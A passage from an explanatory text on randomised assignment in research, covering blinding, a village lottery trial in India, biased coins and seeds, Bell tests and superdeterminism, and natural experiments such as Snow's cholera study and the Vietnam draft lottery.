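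The researchers had asked the students many questions in advance, including how much they liked each subject. Adjusting for the answers by ordinary regression removed 84 to 94% of the bias, and other methods removed between 58 and 96%. Adjusting only for sex, age, marital status and ethnicity, which most surveys record, worked poorly.

These students chose freely, with little at stake and no pressure. Their choices still biased the results, but most of the bias disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the factors behind those choices. So the bias came from the students' likes and abilities, which influenced both their choices and their test scores. Choosing itself may also have contributed, for example if students try harder in a session they picked, but the small bias left after adjustment suggests that this effect was minor here.

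The experiment is an easy test for adjustment, though. People have fairly simple reasons for choosing half an hour of mathematics or of vocabulary, and the researchers knew enough to ask about them. People go to hospital or accept a colonoscopy for reasons that are harder to list, and investigators can rarely question them beforehand.

### Knowing which group you are in

Concealment ends when a patient enters the trial. After that, patients, nurses and the people who measure the results may all behave differently if they know who got which treatment. This breaks the exclusion condition. Investigators try to prevent it by blinding, which means keeping these people from knowing the assignments.

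Any trial can have concealed allocation, since somebody can always keep the next assignment out of sight. Blinding is often only partly possible, because a child, for example, knows whether she is drinking milk. The streptomycin trial had no dummy injections, but the three specialists who graded the chest X-rays and the bacteriologists who examined the sputum didn't know which patients had received the drug. Simpson's parades of Scottish schoolchildren used the same idea 20 years earlier.

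Blinding is one more reason to avoid fixed sequences. Streptomycin can damage the inner ear and make patients giddy. If a trial alternated patients between streptomycin and dummy injections, the staff could work out every patient's treatment from a single giddy patient. In a random sequence, the giddiness would reveal only that patient's treatment. Senn makes this argument in reply to the suggestion that a trial can be properly blind without being random.

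Evidence on how much blinding matters is mixed. Savović and colleagues found that trials without double blinding exaggerated benefits by about 13% on average, mostly for outcomes that require judgement. *Impact of Blinding on Estimated Treatment Effects in Randomised Clinical Trials* (Moustgaard and colleagues, 2020) compared blinded and unblinded trials within 142 reviews and found no clear average difference, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a substantial one.

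For the whole 15 months, the hospitals didn't tell the streptomycin patients that they were in a trial, so patients on bed rest couldn't be disappointed at having missed the new drug. Researchers now have to tell people that they are in a study and how the groups are chosen, and this knowledge may have effects of its own.

### A lottery in the village square

Hnilo (2026), in *RCTs, Awareness, and Assignment Effects*, tested this in 2025 with about 1,700 farmers in 108 villages in southern India. The treatment, modelled on a large government programme, was a laboratory test of the farmer's soil, with advice on fertiliser and a subsidy to buy it. In 78 of the villages, about a third of the farmers were chosen at random to get the treatment. The other 30 villages served as benchmarks. Everybody got the treatment in 15 of them, and nobody did in the other 15.

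In half of the 78 villages, the farmers gathered in a public place and each drew a ball from a closed bag. A green ball meant a soil test. In the other half, the farmers also gathered, but a member of the survey team read out the names of those who would get a test and explained that a computer in the office had picked them at random. The laboratory results arrived about two months later. Hnilo surveyed the farmers before the draw, during the wait and after the results.

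After the soil results arrived, the programme's estimated effects depended on the kind of draw. The table shows the farmers' scores on an index of how much they knew about farming and how much they valued information about their soil. The scores are in standard deviations and are adjusted for each farmer's starting point. All are below zero because every group scored lower in July than the farmers had before the draw.

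| | Farmers without the test | Farmers with the test | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer draw | −1.33 | −1.29 | +0.04 |
| Public lottery | −1.19 | −1.31 | −0.12 |

Farmers who got the soil test scored almost the same whether their village used a computer draw or a public lottery. Farmers who missed out scored higher if they had lost a public lottery than if a computer had passed them over. That is why the test seems to do harm in the lottery villages and to have little effect in the others. Perhaps losing in front of the neighbours made farmers look for information elsewhere, but Hnilo's experiment can't identify the reason.

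The paper's abstract says such differences emerge before the treatment is delivered. This is true of the farmers without the test. During the wait, those who had lost the lottery already differed from those the computer had not selected, in their farming practices, their handling of money and how much they credited their own efforts for their results. But the gap between farmers with and without the promise of a test, which a trial would report as the effect, did not differ reliably between the two kinds of draw until the soil results had arrived.

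The findings are only suggestive. The 0.15-point difference between the two effects in the table is about twice its standard error, which is borderline. For the three indices closest to farming, a joint test puts the probability that chance alone would produce differences this large at 0.6%, and a more cautious version puts it at 2.2%. With all seven indices, the cautious version gives 21%. The analysis covers only 701 of the nearly 1,200 farmers in these villages, because the rest missed at least one survey. By the second survey, 26% of the farmers in the lottery villages and 20% of those in the computer villages had dropped out. If disappointed losers were more likely to leave, the losers who stayed may have been unusually keen.

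The random draw was sound in both the lottery villages and the computer villages, so each trial correctly compares the farmers who were picked with those who were not. But being passed over was a different experience in each. A lottery trial measures the effect of a soil test compared with losing a public lottery, while the government wants to know the effect compared with never having heard of a draw. In villages where nobody got a test, farmers were more like those passed over by the computer than those who lost the lottery. That favours assignment by computer, which is already the usual method. Of about 5,000 trials in the main registry for economists, 81% used a computer and 6% a public lottery.

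### Does the source itself make the difference?

The method of assignment affected the results in the Indian villages, but this doesn't show that replacing a person with a dice roll would affect them. Chance picked the farmers in both kinds of village, so the difference can't be one between an agent and a device. The lottery even involved the farmers more directly, because they drew from the bag themselves. If a human act gave an assignment special authority, the lottery trials should have been the more trustworthy ones.

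The farmers reacted to what they saw, heard and believed. Suppose that a computer had already picked the names, and a conjuror made sure that each farmer drew the ball that matched the list. Farmers who didn't notice the trick would presumably react just as they did to a real lottery. Or suppose that an official freely picked the names in private and announced that a computer had done it. The farmers would presumably react as they did to the computer. In both cases, their belief about the source would produce the reaction, even though the belief was false.

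The farmers often misunderstood how the selection had worked. When Hnilo's team asked them about it in July, only about 20% in the lottery villages could explain it properly. In the computer villages, 12.5% of the farmers who got the test and 5.5% of those who didn't gave an answer that clearly referred to chance. Some thought the researchers had selected people for their personal qualities.

The belief that someone freely chose an assignment can affect the outcome. A girl who thinks her teacher picked her for extra lessons because she is promising may work harder than one who thinks her name came out of a hat. Investigators can treat this belief as they treat the expectations that come with a new pill, by giving both groups the same belief, or at least telling them the same thing, and comparing the results. They don't need to settle whether the teacher's choice was free.

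If the official picked farmers by hand and told them so, the pick would also differ from the computer's because it would not be random. Hnilo cites research that India's farm advisers tend to favour successful farmers and neglect those of low caste. Even if an official who knows the village chose honestly and under no pressure, the soil tests would still go mostly to farmers who were already likely to have better harvests.

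## Does the roll have to be undetermined?

The computer that picked farmers in the Indian villages almost certainly calculated its random numbers from a formula, so once the program started, it could produce only one list of names. Likewise, Maria's die obeys ordinary mechanics, so the way the nurse throws it determines which number comes up. If a free choice is one that could have gone otherwise, neither the computer's selection nor the die roll is free.

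*Free will and randomness* quotes David Hume's 1748 remark that chance is "universally allowed to have no existence". Randomising works even if Hume was right. Suppose the state of the world a century ago already fixed everything that happens in Maria's trial. Somebody with complete knowledge could then have drawn up two lists, one of each patient's pair of potential outcomes and the other of the number each patient will roll. The comparison is fair if the lists are unrelated, whether or not anyone could have written them in advance.

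### What a chance device is built to do

The mechanics are easier to follow with a coin than with a die. Suppose a coin starts heads up, spins at 40 turns a second and lands in the thrower's hand after half a second. It makes 20 full turns and shows heads. At 41 turns a second it makes 20 and a half turns and shows tails. Most people can't control their thumbs that precisely, so they can't choose the result. If the coin turned only four times a second, it would make two turns, and the thrower would have to spin it a quarter faster to get tails, which a practised person might manage.

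The statistician Persi Diaconis had Harvard engineers build a coin-tossing machine that removes the variation between throws. According to Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004), a coin that the machine launches in exactly the same way lands in exactly the same way. People vary the height and speed of their throws and the angle at which they catch the coin. A 50% chance of heads can therefore describe the whole range of throws that a person makes, about half of which end in heads. That share gets closer to half as the coin goes faster, because a smaller change in the throw is then enough to change the result. *Physics Today* (2011) describes the mathematician Joseph Keller's proof that an idealised coin, with no thickness and no bounce, becomes exactly fair only in the limit of infinite speed and spin.

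A chance device is built so that its result depends on details that are too small to control and have nothing to do with the patients. When a die is rolled, for example, each bounce magnifies small differences in how it hit the table.

The roll and Maria's illness may share a cause. A cold night could worsen her pneumonia and also stiffen the nurse's fingers, changing how the die lands. Strictly, this breaks Woodward's condition about shared causes. But it doesn't bias the assignment, because stiff fingers change odd numbers to even about as often as even to odd. Knowing that the night was cold therefore helps predict how ill Maria is, but not whether the roll is odd.

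### A coin that favours the side it started on

Real coins, however, should land slightly more often on the side that faced up at the start, as Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery worked out. People rarely flip a coin perfectly end over end, so it wobbles as it spins. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains the effect with an imaginary arrow sticking straight out of the coin's face. As the coin wobbles, the arrow's tip travels round a circle that usually lies more on the starting side, so the starting face points up for more than half of the flight. The three mathematicians used high-speed video and coins with ribbons attached to estimate how much people's flips wobble, and predicted that a coin would land on its starting side about 51% of the time.

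Su, in *Are Coins Fair?*, estimates that it takes about 250,000 flips to tell 51% from 50% with any confidence. In an earlier test, two people made 20,000 flips each. One always started with heads up and got 10,231 heads, while the other always started with tails up and got 10,014 tails, so the evidence was ambiguous.

*Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 flips by 48 people, who used 44 kinds of coin, caught them in the hand and filmed themselves. The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8%, which is about nine standard errors above half. They landed heads 50.0% of the time, because about half the flips started from each side.

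For most people, the coin landed on its starting side in between 49% and 52% of flips, but for one person it did so in 60% of 2,800 flips. The bias shrank as people flipped more, perhaps because practice made their flips less wobbly.

Diaconis told Science News that "you can't toss a coin fairly", but a randomised trial doesn't need a coin that is fair in this sense. If the nurse always starts with heads up, and heads means the drug, every patient has a 50.8% chance of getting the drug, however ill they are, and about 203 of 400 patients get it. The groups are slightly unequal in size, but neither is sicker on average. Even if the person with the 60% bias tossed the coin, about 240 patients would get the drug and 160 would not, and the standard error of the comparison would rise only from about 4.9 to 5.1 percentage points.

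Fisher's odds also still hold. If eight patients' flips happen to send four of them to the drug, each of the 70 possible sets of four was equally likely. With a 60% chance of the drug on each flip, every such set has the same probability, 0.6⁴ × 0.4⁴.

The bias becomes a problem if the starting side depends on the patient, even though the coin obeys the same mechanics. Suppose the nurse, perhaps without noticing, starts with heads up for severe cases and tails up for mild ones. With the average person's bias, the drug in the invented pneumonia trial would appear to add 9.4 points instead of 10. With the 60% bias, 120 severe and 80 mild patients get the drug, exactly as they did with the unconsciously swayed doctor, and the drug again appears to add only 2 points.

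Analysts who know the bias and have a record of the starting sides can undo the damage by dividing recoveries by the chances of assignment, as in the simulation by Aronow and colleagues:

| | Severe cases | Mild cases | Total out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 48 ÷ 0.6 = 80 | 64 ÷ 0.4 = 160 | 240 (60%) |
| Recovered without the drug | 24 ÷ 0.4 = 60 | 84 ÷ 0.6 = 140 | 200 (50%) |

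The gap is 10 points again. Shaking the coin in closed hands before each flip would be simpler, so that the starting side is unrelated to the patient.

### Numbers that a program works out

Most trials now use pseudo-random numbers, which a program computes from a starting number called the seed. A very small program might start with the seed 7, multiply it by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. The multiplication and addition give 38, which leaves a remainder of 6. Doing the same to 6 gives 1, and the sequence continues 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, before returning to 7 and repeating.

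If a number of 8 or above means the drug, the seed assigns the first three patients to usual care, the next three to the drug, the seventh to usual care and the eighth to the drug. The arithmetic uses no information about the patients, so the assignment is as unrelated to their health as a die roll.

Assigning treatments by odd and even numbers would be a mistake here, because this sequence strictly alternates between them and doctors could foresee the next assignment. Real programs use far larger numbers and mix them much more thoroughly, so that nobody who sees some of the assignments can guess the rest. They are just as deterministic as the toy example. The determinism is useful, because an auditor with the seed can regenerate the whole list and check whether the staff followed it.

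The choice of seed matters as much as the formula. An investigator who tries twenty seeds and keeps the one that puts the most mild cases in the drug group has in effect rerolled the die until the result favoured the drug.

An undetermined device could not prevent this kind of mistake either. Most physicists think that nothing fixes in advance when a radioactive atom will decay. Suppose one team uses a Geiger counter to make a random list for assigning 400 patients to a heart drug, and a second team reuses the list to study a diet in the same patients. Everyone on the drug is now also on the diet, so neither team can tell which of the two helped. Even if the decays were undetermined, the list in the second study is tied to the drug, which is another cause of the patients' health.

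### An experiment that assumes free choice

Physicists have had to be more careful than doctors about what counts as random, because experiments that test a result John Bell proved in 1964 rely on an assumption called "freedom of choice". *Bell's Theorem, Quantum Probabilities, and Superdeterminism* (Chen, 2020) gives a version of Bell's result that needs only percentages.

A calcium atom can emit two photons, or particles of light, that fly off in opposite directions. Each meets a polarising filter, like the lens of a pair of polarised sunglasses, and either passes through or doesn't. The physicists can turn each filter to 0, 30 or 60 degrees. Quantum mechanics predicts how often the two photons' results will differ, meaning that one passes and the other doesn't:

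- If both filters have the same angle, the results never differ.
- If the angles are 30 degrees apart, the results differ for 25% of the pairs.
- If the angles are 60 degrees apart, the results differ for 75% of the pairs.

Suppose that nothing done to one photon can instantly affect the other, an assumption physicists call locality. The photons always behave the same way when their filters are set to the same angle, so each pair must then set off with hidden properties that settle whether its photons will pass at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. One pair's photons might pass at 0 and 30 degrees but not at 60.

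This type gives different results at 0 and 60 degrees because its result changes between 30 and 60. In general, a pair can differ between 0 and 60 only if it differs between 0 and 30 or between 30 and 60. Each happens for 25% of pairs, so at most 50% can differ between 0 and 60. But quantum mechanics predicts 75%, and many experiments have confirmed its predictions. Chen concludes that locality is false and that distant events can influence each other instantaneously.

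The argument has a gap. Physicists can test each pair with only one combination of angles, just as a patient either gets the drug or doesn't. The three percentages therefore come from three different batches of pairs, and adding them up makes sense only if each batch fairly represents all the pairs. If pairs whose results differ between 0 and 60 degrees turned up more often when the filters were at 0 and 60, a local theory could account for the 75%. This would be selection bias. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (Abellán, Acín and colleagues, 2018) accordingly describes a Bell test as "a randomized trial".

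So the filter settings must be independent of the photons' hidden properties. Physicists also call this assumption statistical independence, which is a better name because it does not refer to anybody's freedom.

### Bell's forgetting machine

*An Exchange on Local Beables* records a 1970s debate about what justifies this assumption. Bell had written that the settings were free variables, "say at the whim of experimenters". Abner Shimony, Michael Horne and John Clauser objected that a proof should not rest on free will, which might not exist.

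They also showed how a Bell test could go wrong without any exotic physics. Somebody makes up a table of settings and results that agrees with quantum mechanics. The manufacturer of the detectors receives the results and programs the detectors to display them whatever the settings. The two physicists' secretaries receive the settings and whisper them to their employers just before each measurement. The physicists then record data that seem to refute locality, although every influence involved is local.

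In his 1977 reply, Bell defended his right to suppose that experimenters have free will, but then offered a weaker assumption, that the settings only need to be "effectively free for the purpose at hand". He considered a random number generator that is perfectly deterministic and cut off from the rest of the world. In principle, its initial state can be worked out from its final state. In practice, Bell argued, it is a "forgetting machine". Suppose its output depends on whether the millionth decimal digit of some input is odd or even. Someone who sees the output learns whether that digit was odd, but this is unlikely to matter for anything else, including what the photons do, so the output is free enough.

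Shimony answered the next year that Bell's wording was still too strong. If the hidden properties include the complete state of the generator, then the output depends on them. But the physicists only need to assume that the output is independent of the much smaller set of facts that affect the photons, which is reasonable. By then, as Shimony said, the two sides almost agreed.

The same reasoning covers Maria's die. Bell also noted that his argument could tolerate a little influence on the settings, since the conflict between locality and quantum mechanics is large. Later theoretical work made this less reassuring by showing that even a modest correlation between the settings and the hidden properties would be enough for a local theory to imitate quantum mechanics.

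### A hundred thousand choosers

Bell thought in the 1970s that having people choose the settings would be impractical because people are too slow. Abellán and colleagues had people choose them on 30 November 2016, in the BIG Bell Test. About 100,000 volunteers played an online game in which they typed zeros and ones as unpredictably as they could, while a program tried to guess the next one. Their 97,347,490 choices went to 12 laboratories on five continents, which used them to set the equipment in 13 experiments.

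People are poor at making random choices. The players chose 0 about 52.4% of the time and switched between 0 and 1 in 64% of consecutive choices, compared with 50% for a fair coin. This didn't spoil the test, just as a biased coin doesn't spoil a trial. The choices need to be independent of the particles, and patterns in them matter only if they make the next setting predictable at the other end.

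Most of the laboratories used a measure called S. Each side has two possible settings, which makes four combinations, and each combination gets a score from +1, if the two results always match, to −1, if they always differ. S is the sum of three of the scores minus the fourth. If hidden properties settle the results in advance, S can't be more than 2, because a pair that matches in the first three combinations has to match in the fourth, which gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. Quantum mechanics allows S to reach about 2.83.

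Two of the laboratories that reported S also ran their experiment with settings from a machine:

| Laboratory | S with human choices | S with machine choices |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 2.639 | 2.643 |
| Munich | 2.427 | 2.413 |

Both differences are well within the margins of error. As far as these experiments could measure, it made no difference whether people or devices chose.

Abellán and colleagues still see an advantage in using people's choices. Trusting a physical device requires an assumption about physics, which the experiment is supposed to test. If human will is free, no such assumption is needed. But anyone who doubts that the device is independent of the particles can have the same doubt about the players, whose brains are also physical. People are also slow. Light crosses a distance equal to the Earth's diameter in 43 milliseconds, much less time than a key press takes, so a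 choice made on one side could in principle have influenced the measurement on the other.

*Experimental test of measurement dependent local Bell inequality with human free will* (2018) describes one of the 13 experiments, which measured how strongly hidden properties would have to constrain the players' choices to explain the result. If the choices were independent and unbiased, each of the four combinations of settings would come up 25% of the time. A local theory could explain the result only if the hidden properties of at least some pairs made at least one combination come up less than about 10% of the time.

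### Settings from old light

Basing the settings on signals from very far away also makes a common influence less plausible. *Testing Bell's Inequality with Cosmic Photons* (2013) proposed using light from quasars, the extremely bright centres of distant galaxies. The setting could depend, for example, on whether a photon from a quasar arrived in an odd or an even microsecond.

Handsteiner, Friedman and colleagues (2016), in *Cosmic Bell Test*, began with stars in the Milky Way. Two telescopes in Vienna each collected light from a star, and the colour of each arriving photon, red or blue, determined the measurement setting on that side. In two runs of 179 seconds each, S was 2.43 and 2.50, which is 7.3 and 11.9 standard deviations above the limit for a local theory. The light had left the nearer star in each run about 600 years earlier, so anything that influenced both the settings and the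 measured photons must have acted at least that long ago. In previous experiments, such an influence could have acted microseconds before the measurement.

Rauch, Handsteiner and colleagues (2018), in *Cosmic Bell Test using Random Measurement Settings from High-Redshift Quasars*, then used two large telescopes on La Palma to collect light that had left one quasar 7.78 billion years ago and another 12.21 billion years ago. In 17 minutes they measured S at 2.65, which is 9.3 standard deviations beyond the limit. By their calculation, this rules out a common influence from 96% of the region of space and time that could have affected the experiment. They had to assume that nothing altered the photons' colours on the way and that the photons they detected were a fair sample of those that were emitted.

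On that assumption, the settings on La Palma were about as determined as settings can be, because the colour of each photon used to choose them was fixed before the Earth existed. Physicists still regard this as better than a new random number from a laboratory device, because the light's source had so little opportunity to be connected to the pair of photons under test.

### The doubt that would undo every trial

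A small group of physicists deny the independence, a view called superdeterminism. Ordinary determinism holds that the past fixes everything that happens, including the filter settings. Superdeterminism adds that the settings are correlated with the particles' hidden properties, so that locality can be true after all.

The most common complaint about superdeterminism is that it would abolish the experimenter's free will. Hossenfelder and Palmer (2019), in *Rethinking Superdeterminism*, call this a red herring, and they are right that superdeterminism raises no difficulty here that ordinary determinism doesn't. They compare it to the law that two electrons can't be in the same state, which nobody thinks violates the free will of a physicist who wants to put them there.

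The complaint about method is harder to answer. Shimony, Horne and Clauser wrote in 1976 that "skepticism of this sort will essentially dismiss all results of scientific experimentation". The philosopher Tim Maudlin, whom Hossenfelder and Palmer quote, imagines a tobacco industry spokesman responding to randomised experiments on mice. The spokesman says the coin flips somehow always put the mice that were going to get cancer anyway into the group exposed to smoke, and no data could refute him. If physicists may argue this way about photons, it seems the tobacco company may do so about mice, and a sceptic may say that Maria's die favoured patients who were about to recover.

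In *Superdeterminism* (2020), a guide defending the view, Hossenfelder and Palmer answer that scientists assume independence in trials with mice "because it works". The tobacco company's claim deserves to fail because it merely asserts a correlation, which could fit any data and so explains nothing. A superdeterministic theory would have to do more, since they hold that a theory explains results only if it lets physicists calculate them more simply than by listing the data. They argue that nobody can tell whether a theory meets this standard just from its denial of independence.

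They also think that mice and photons differ in a relevant way. If investigators draw one group of volunteers in January and another in February, they have every reason to expect that the February group would have given much the same results in January. The argument in a Bell test depends on what February's particles would have done with January's settings, and a law of nature might rule out that combination, much as one rules out two electrons in the same state. They say that even though the assumption works for large objects, it may not hold for quantum ones.

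Baas and Le Bihan (2020), in *What does the world look like according to superdeterminism?*, argue that superdeterminism creates a significant problem for the use of independence in the rest of science. *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) reports their conclusion that only an "exceptionalist" version is admissible, which gives up independence for Bell tests and keeps it everywhere else. Such a version needs a reason for the exception. Chen argues that a superdeterministic theory may need an extremely complicated initial state of the universe, which would make it much less likely to be true than a theory without locality. *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (2025) disputes that every version needs such fine-tuning, and describes others that rely on statistical flukes or on laws that exclude certain combinations.

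Suppose a laboratory uses numbers from one generator both to set the filters in its photon experiment and to divide its mice into groups. A superdeterminist has to hold that the numbers are correlated with hidden properties of the photons but not with the health of the mice. This is consistent, but it needs a detailed theory, and Hossenfelder and Palmer describe the existing attempts as still in their infancy. Bell said he would listen if somebody produced such a theory, but would not try to make one himself.

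Replacing the generator with a person wouldn't support either side. If the photons' hidden properties are correlated with the settings, they are also correlated with the key presses of the 100,000 players, because the players' choices gave the same results as the machine's.

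## Can treatments be assigned by chance when nobody is experimenting?

The light that set the filters on La Palma left its quasars billions of years before anybody planned the experiment, but physicists built the apparatus and decided which setting each colour would produce. In a natural experiment, researchers don't arrange the assignment. They notice afterwards that nature or society has assigned a treatment in a way close to chance.

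With no protocol to consult, researchers have to reconstruct how treatments were assigned. They need to know how close the assignment came to chance, and whether it could have affected the outcome other than through the treatment.

### Two water companies in one street

Cholera returned to London in the summer of 1854. Many doctors blamed foul air, but John Snow thought people caught it by swallowing something from the excreta of earlier patients, often in drinking water.

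Two companies piped Thames water to south London. Between the epidemics of 1849 and 1853, the Lambeth Company moved its intake upstream to Thames Ditton, out of reach of the city's sewage. The Southwark and Vauxhall Company kept pumping from the river at Battersea. The companies had once competed for customers, so both had laid pipes in many streets, and neighbouring houses often had different suppliers. About 300,000 people lived in the area both companies supplied.

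Nobody assigned houses to water companies by lot. The owner or occupier of each house had picked a company years before, and a careful landlord might have picked differently from a careless one. But both companies were selling dirty water at the time, so they can't have been choosing the clean supply. In *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* (1856), Snow also notes that the districts where Lambeth had customers had suffered slightly more than the others in 1849, before Lambeth moved its intake. If landlords had sorted healthier people into Lambeth houses, the difference should have shown up then.

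Snow went to the addresses of people who had died and asked which company supplied the house. Many residents couldn't say until they had found a receipt. When he doubted an answer, he tested the water for salt. Sea water had come up the Thames that dry summer, and water from Southwark and Vauxhall contained nearly 40 grains of salt per gallon, compared with about one grain in water from Lambeth. The table shows deaths per 100,000 customers.

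| Period in 1854 | Southwark and Vauxhall | Lambeth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four weeks | 107 | 8 | 13 to 1 |
| Next three weeks | 367 | 48 | 8 to 1 |
| Last ten weeks | 917 | 180 | 5 to 1 |

The ratio probably fell because people also caught cholera from one another. As more of their neighbours fell ill, Lambeth customers faced a growing risk regardless of their own water supply.

These figures cover everybody the two companies supplied, including people in districts that only one of them reached. The John Snow Archive and Research Companion's overview of the study explains that Snow wanted to compare houses within the mixed area. But in 1854 nobody could tell him how many houses each company served there, so he could count the deaths but not the people at risk. The General Board of Health published the missing numbers in 1856. In the 21 sub-districts that Snow had investigated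 himself, there were 47.2 deaths per 10,000 Southwark and Vauxhall customers in the first seven weeks, and 6.8 per 10,000 Lambeth customers.

Even that comparison pools very different places. In Brixton, Lambeth supplied more than four houses in five, while in one part of Kennington it supplied about one in seven. Snow's table gives both companies' death rates for each sub-district, which allows a stricter test. Customers of both companies died in 15 sub-districts, and Southwark and Vauxhall had the higher rate in all 15. If the company made no difference and either was equally likely to have the higher rate, the chance of this result would be 1 in 32,768. But as with Lind's sailors, that calculation assumes a random draw, and nobody made one.

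John Simon, who wrote the Board's report, found a ratio of only 3½ to 1 over the whole epidemic, where Snow found 6 to 1. Snow thought Simon's figure was lower because his staff had matched lists of addresses in an office, although many houses had no number and poor families often gave the registrar the wrong one. Most of the deaths were in Southwark and Vauxhall houses, so most mistakes would move a death to Lambeth. If clerks put one death in ten under the wrong company, a true ratio of 6 to 1 would look like 3 to 1.

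Koch and Denike (2006) also criticised Snow's arithmetic, arguing that he had made serious conceptual mistakes. Coleman (2020), in *Re-Evaluating John Snow's 1856 South London Study*, replies that they misread the historical record and altered the original data, and that modern methods strongly support Snow.

The exclusion condition is unusually safe here. A water company affects a household through its water, and people who don't know their supplier can't change their habits because of it. But the treatment was everything in the water, including sewage and salt, so Snow needed other evidence that ordinary dirt was harmless. He had some from Broad Street in Westminster. A cesspool had been seeping into the well there for months while hundreds of people drank the water, with only a few scattered cases of cholera nearby. Then a cholera patient used the privy above the cesspool, and more than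 500 people fell ill within two or three days.

### A lottery that nobody stirred

The United States government used a lottery to choose soldiers for the Vietnam War. It wanted the choice to be fair and had no plan to study what became of the men. On 1 December 1969, officials drew 366 capsules from a bowl, one for each possible birthday. Men born on 14 September, the first date drawn, got number 1, and the army would call them first. In 1970 it called men with numbers up to 195.

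*Randomization and Social Affairs* (Fienberg, 1971) reprints a newspaper account of the preparations. Officials put the January capsules in a box and pushed them to one side with a cardboard divider. They poured in the February capsules, pushed the two months together, and did the same for each month through December. The January capsules were therefore mixed eleven times and the December capsules once. A colonel shook the box a few times, carried it up three flights of stairs, and later carried it back down. Somebody then emptied it into the bowl. Nobody stirred the capsules, and the people drawing them mostly took them from the top.

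If the mixing had worked, the numbers for each month would have averaged about 183.5. The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported averages ranging from 225.8 for March to 121.5 for December, which is about 3.4 standard errors below the expected value. Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, reports that 109 of the 183 birthdays in the second half of the year drew a number in the lower half of the range, compared with 74 in the first half. The next year's draw, which used a more elaborate procedure, shows no such bias.

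The officials could have learned from the draft lottery of 1940, in which their predecessors poured 9,000 capsules into a bowl in lots of about a hundred and stirred them with a small paddle. No number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws, which by Fienberg's figures would happen by chance less than once in 10^41 lotteries.

The 1969 draft lottery made men with December birthdays more likely to face the draft. This can bias comparisons between men with different draft risks, because people born at different times of year come from somewhat different families, as Buckles and Hungerman found. Researchers can remove most of the bias by comparing men born in the same month. They can also look at women born on the same dates, whom the army did not draft. If something about December birthdays shortened lives, it should shorten women's lives as well.

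### Counting the dead by their birthdays

Without a lottery, it is very hard to learn how military service affects people, because army doctors turn away the sick. More than twenty years after the Second World War, white American veterans still had much lower death rates than white men in general, but this is not evidence that the war was good for them.

The Vietnam researchers had death records but often no list of survivors, so they looked at what share of the dead had been eligible for the draft. About 53.8% of the men born in 1950 had birthdays that made them eligible. If eligibility had no effect on dying, about the same share of the dead should have had such birthdays. Farbmacher and Groh (2025), in *Killed in and after Action*, first used the casualty records of men in the Selective Service system to check whether the lottery had changed who died in the war.

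| Year of birth | Combat deaths | Eligible birthdays expected | Eligible birthdays observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 731 | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| 1951 | 87 | 34.3% | 60.9% |
| 1952 | 7 | 25.9% | 42.9% |

Among men born in 1950 who died in or after 1970, the observed share with eligible birthdays was 76.6%. Men with eligible birthdays were therefore about 2.8 times as likely to be among those deaths as men without them. The other 23.4% had numbers too high to be drafted. Some had enlisted before the lottery. Others probably volunteered because they expected to be drafted anyway, since the cutoff of 195 came out only later in 1970. As in the colonoscopy trial, chance influenced who got the treatment but did not fully determine it.

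The evidence on deaths after the war is mixed. A 1986 study by Norman Hearst and colleagues looked at deaths in California and Pennsylvania between 1974 and 1983. According to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *Deaths of Despair*, draft-eligible men had a 13% higher suicide rate and an 8% higher rate of death in motor accidents. When Angrist, Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin reanalysed the same data ten years later, they found no significant effect.

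Conley and Heerwig (2009), in *The Long-Term Effects of Military Conscription on Mortality*, examined 372,128 deaths between 1989 and 2002 of men and women born from 1950 to 1952. They found no effect on deaths overall, or on suicide, accidents, cancer, heart disease or liver disease. Farbmacher and Groh found an excess of 1.09% for deaths between 1975 and 2007, but only among Black men born in 1950. They argue that few men born later saw combat, so including them in the analysis hides the effect. That is reasonable, and the casualty table supports it. But Conley and Heerwig's one sign of harm was in a different group, men with some college education, so chance is a serious possible explanation for both results.

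The null results don't show that combat is harmless either. Suppose combat raises a man's later risk of death by 20%, and a low lottery number sends an extra 5 men in 100 into combat. The death rate among all the men with low numbers then rises by only 1%. Conley and Heerwig had death records for a quarter of a million men, which is barely enough to detect a difference that small.

### What men did about a low number

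Angrist found in 1990 that white veterans earned about 15% less than similar men who hadn't served, while nonwhite veterans lost nothing. Angrist and Chen report in *Long-term Consequences of Vietnam-era Conscription* that the loss for white veterans was close to zero by the 2000 census. They also found that veterans had gained a good deal of schooling, apparently because the GI Bill paid for it.

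Schooling under the GI Bill does not break the exclusion condition, because men got it by serving, which makes it part of the effect of service. The condition does break if a man with a low number stayed in college to put off the draft, because the lottery then changed his education, and probably his pay, even if he never served. Employers could also react to the numbers, for example by passing over a young man whom the army might take in a few months.

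Dividing by the uptake magnifies any effect the lottery has on earnings other than through military service. Suppose that a low draft number raises the share of men who serve by 15 percentage points, and that it also leads 5 men in 100 to get extra schooling worth $1,000 a year. The schooling adds $50 to the average earnings of men with low numbers. Dividing by 0.15 turns that into $333, so researchers will understate what each veteran lost by $333 a year. The army did nothing to hide the numbers, and newspapers printed them. A trial designer would have anticipated this problem and might have been able to prevent at least part of it.

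Conley and Heerwig checked death records for signs of the college route. Educated people live longer, so if a low number had pushed many men into college, it should have protected some of them. Conley and Heerwig found a weak pattern in the opposite direction, which is mildly reassuring about deaths but provides little evidence about pay.

### The toss at conception

A third kind of assignment involves no officials or landlords. People carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent. Each egg or sperm cell gets one of the parent's two copies, and which one it gets is very nearly a coin toss. If a mother has one copy of type A and one of type B, each of her children has a 50% chance of getting the A, whatever the child later eats, earns or smokes.

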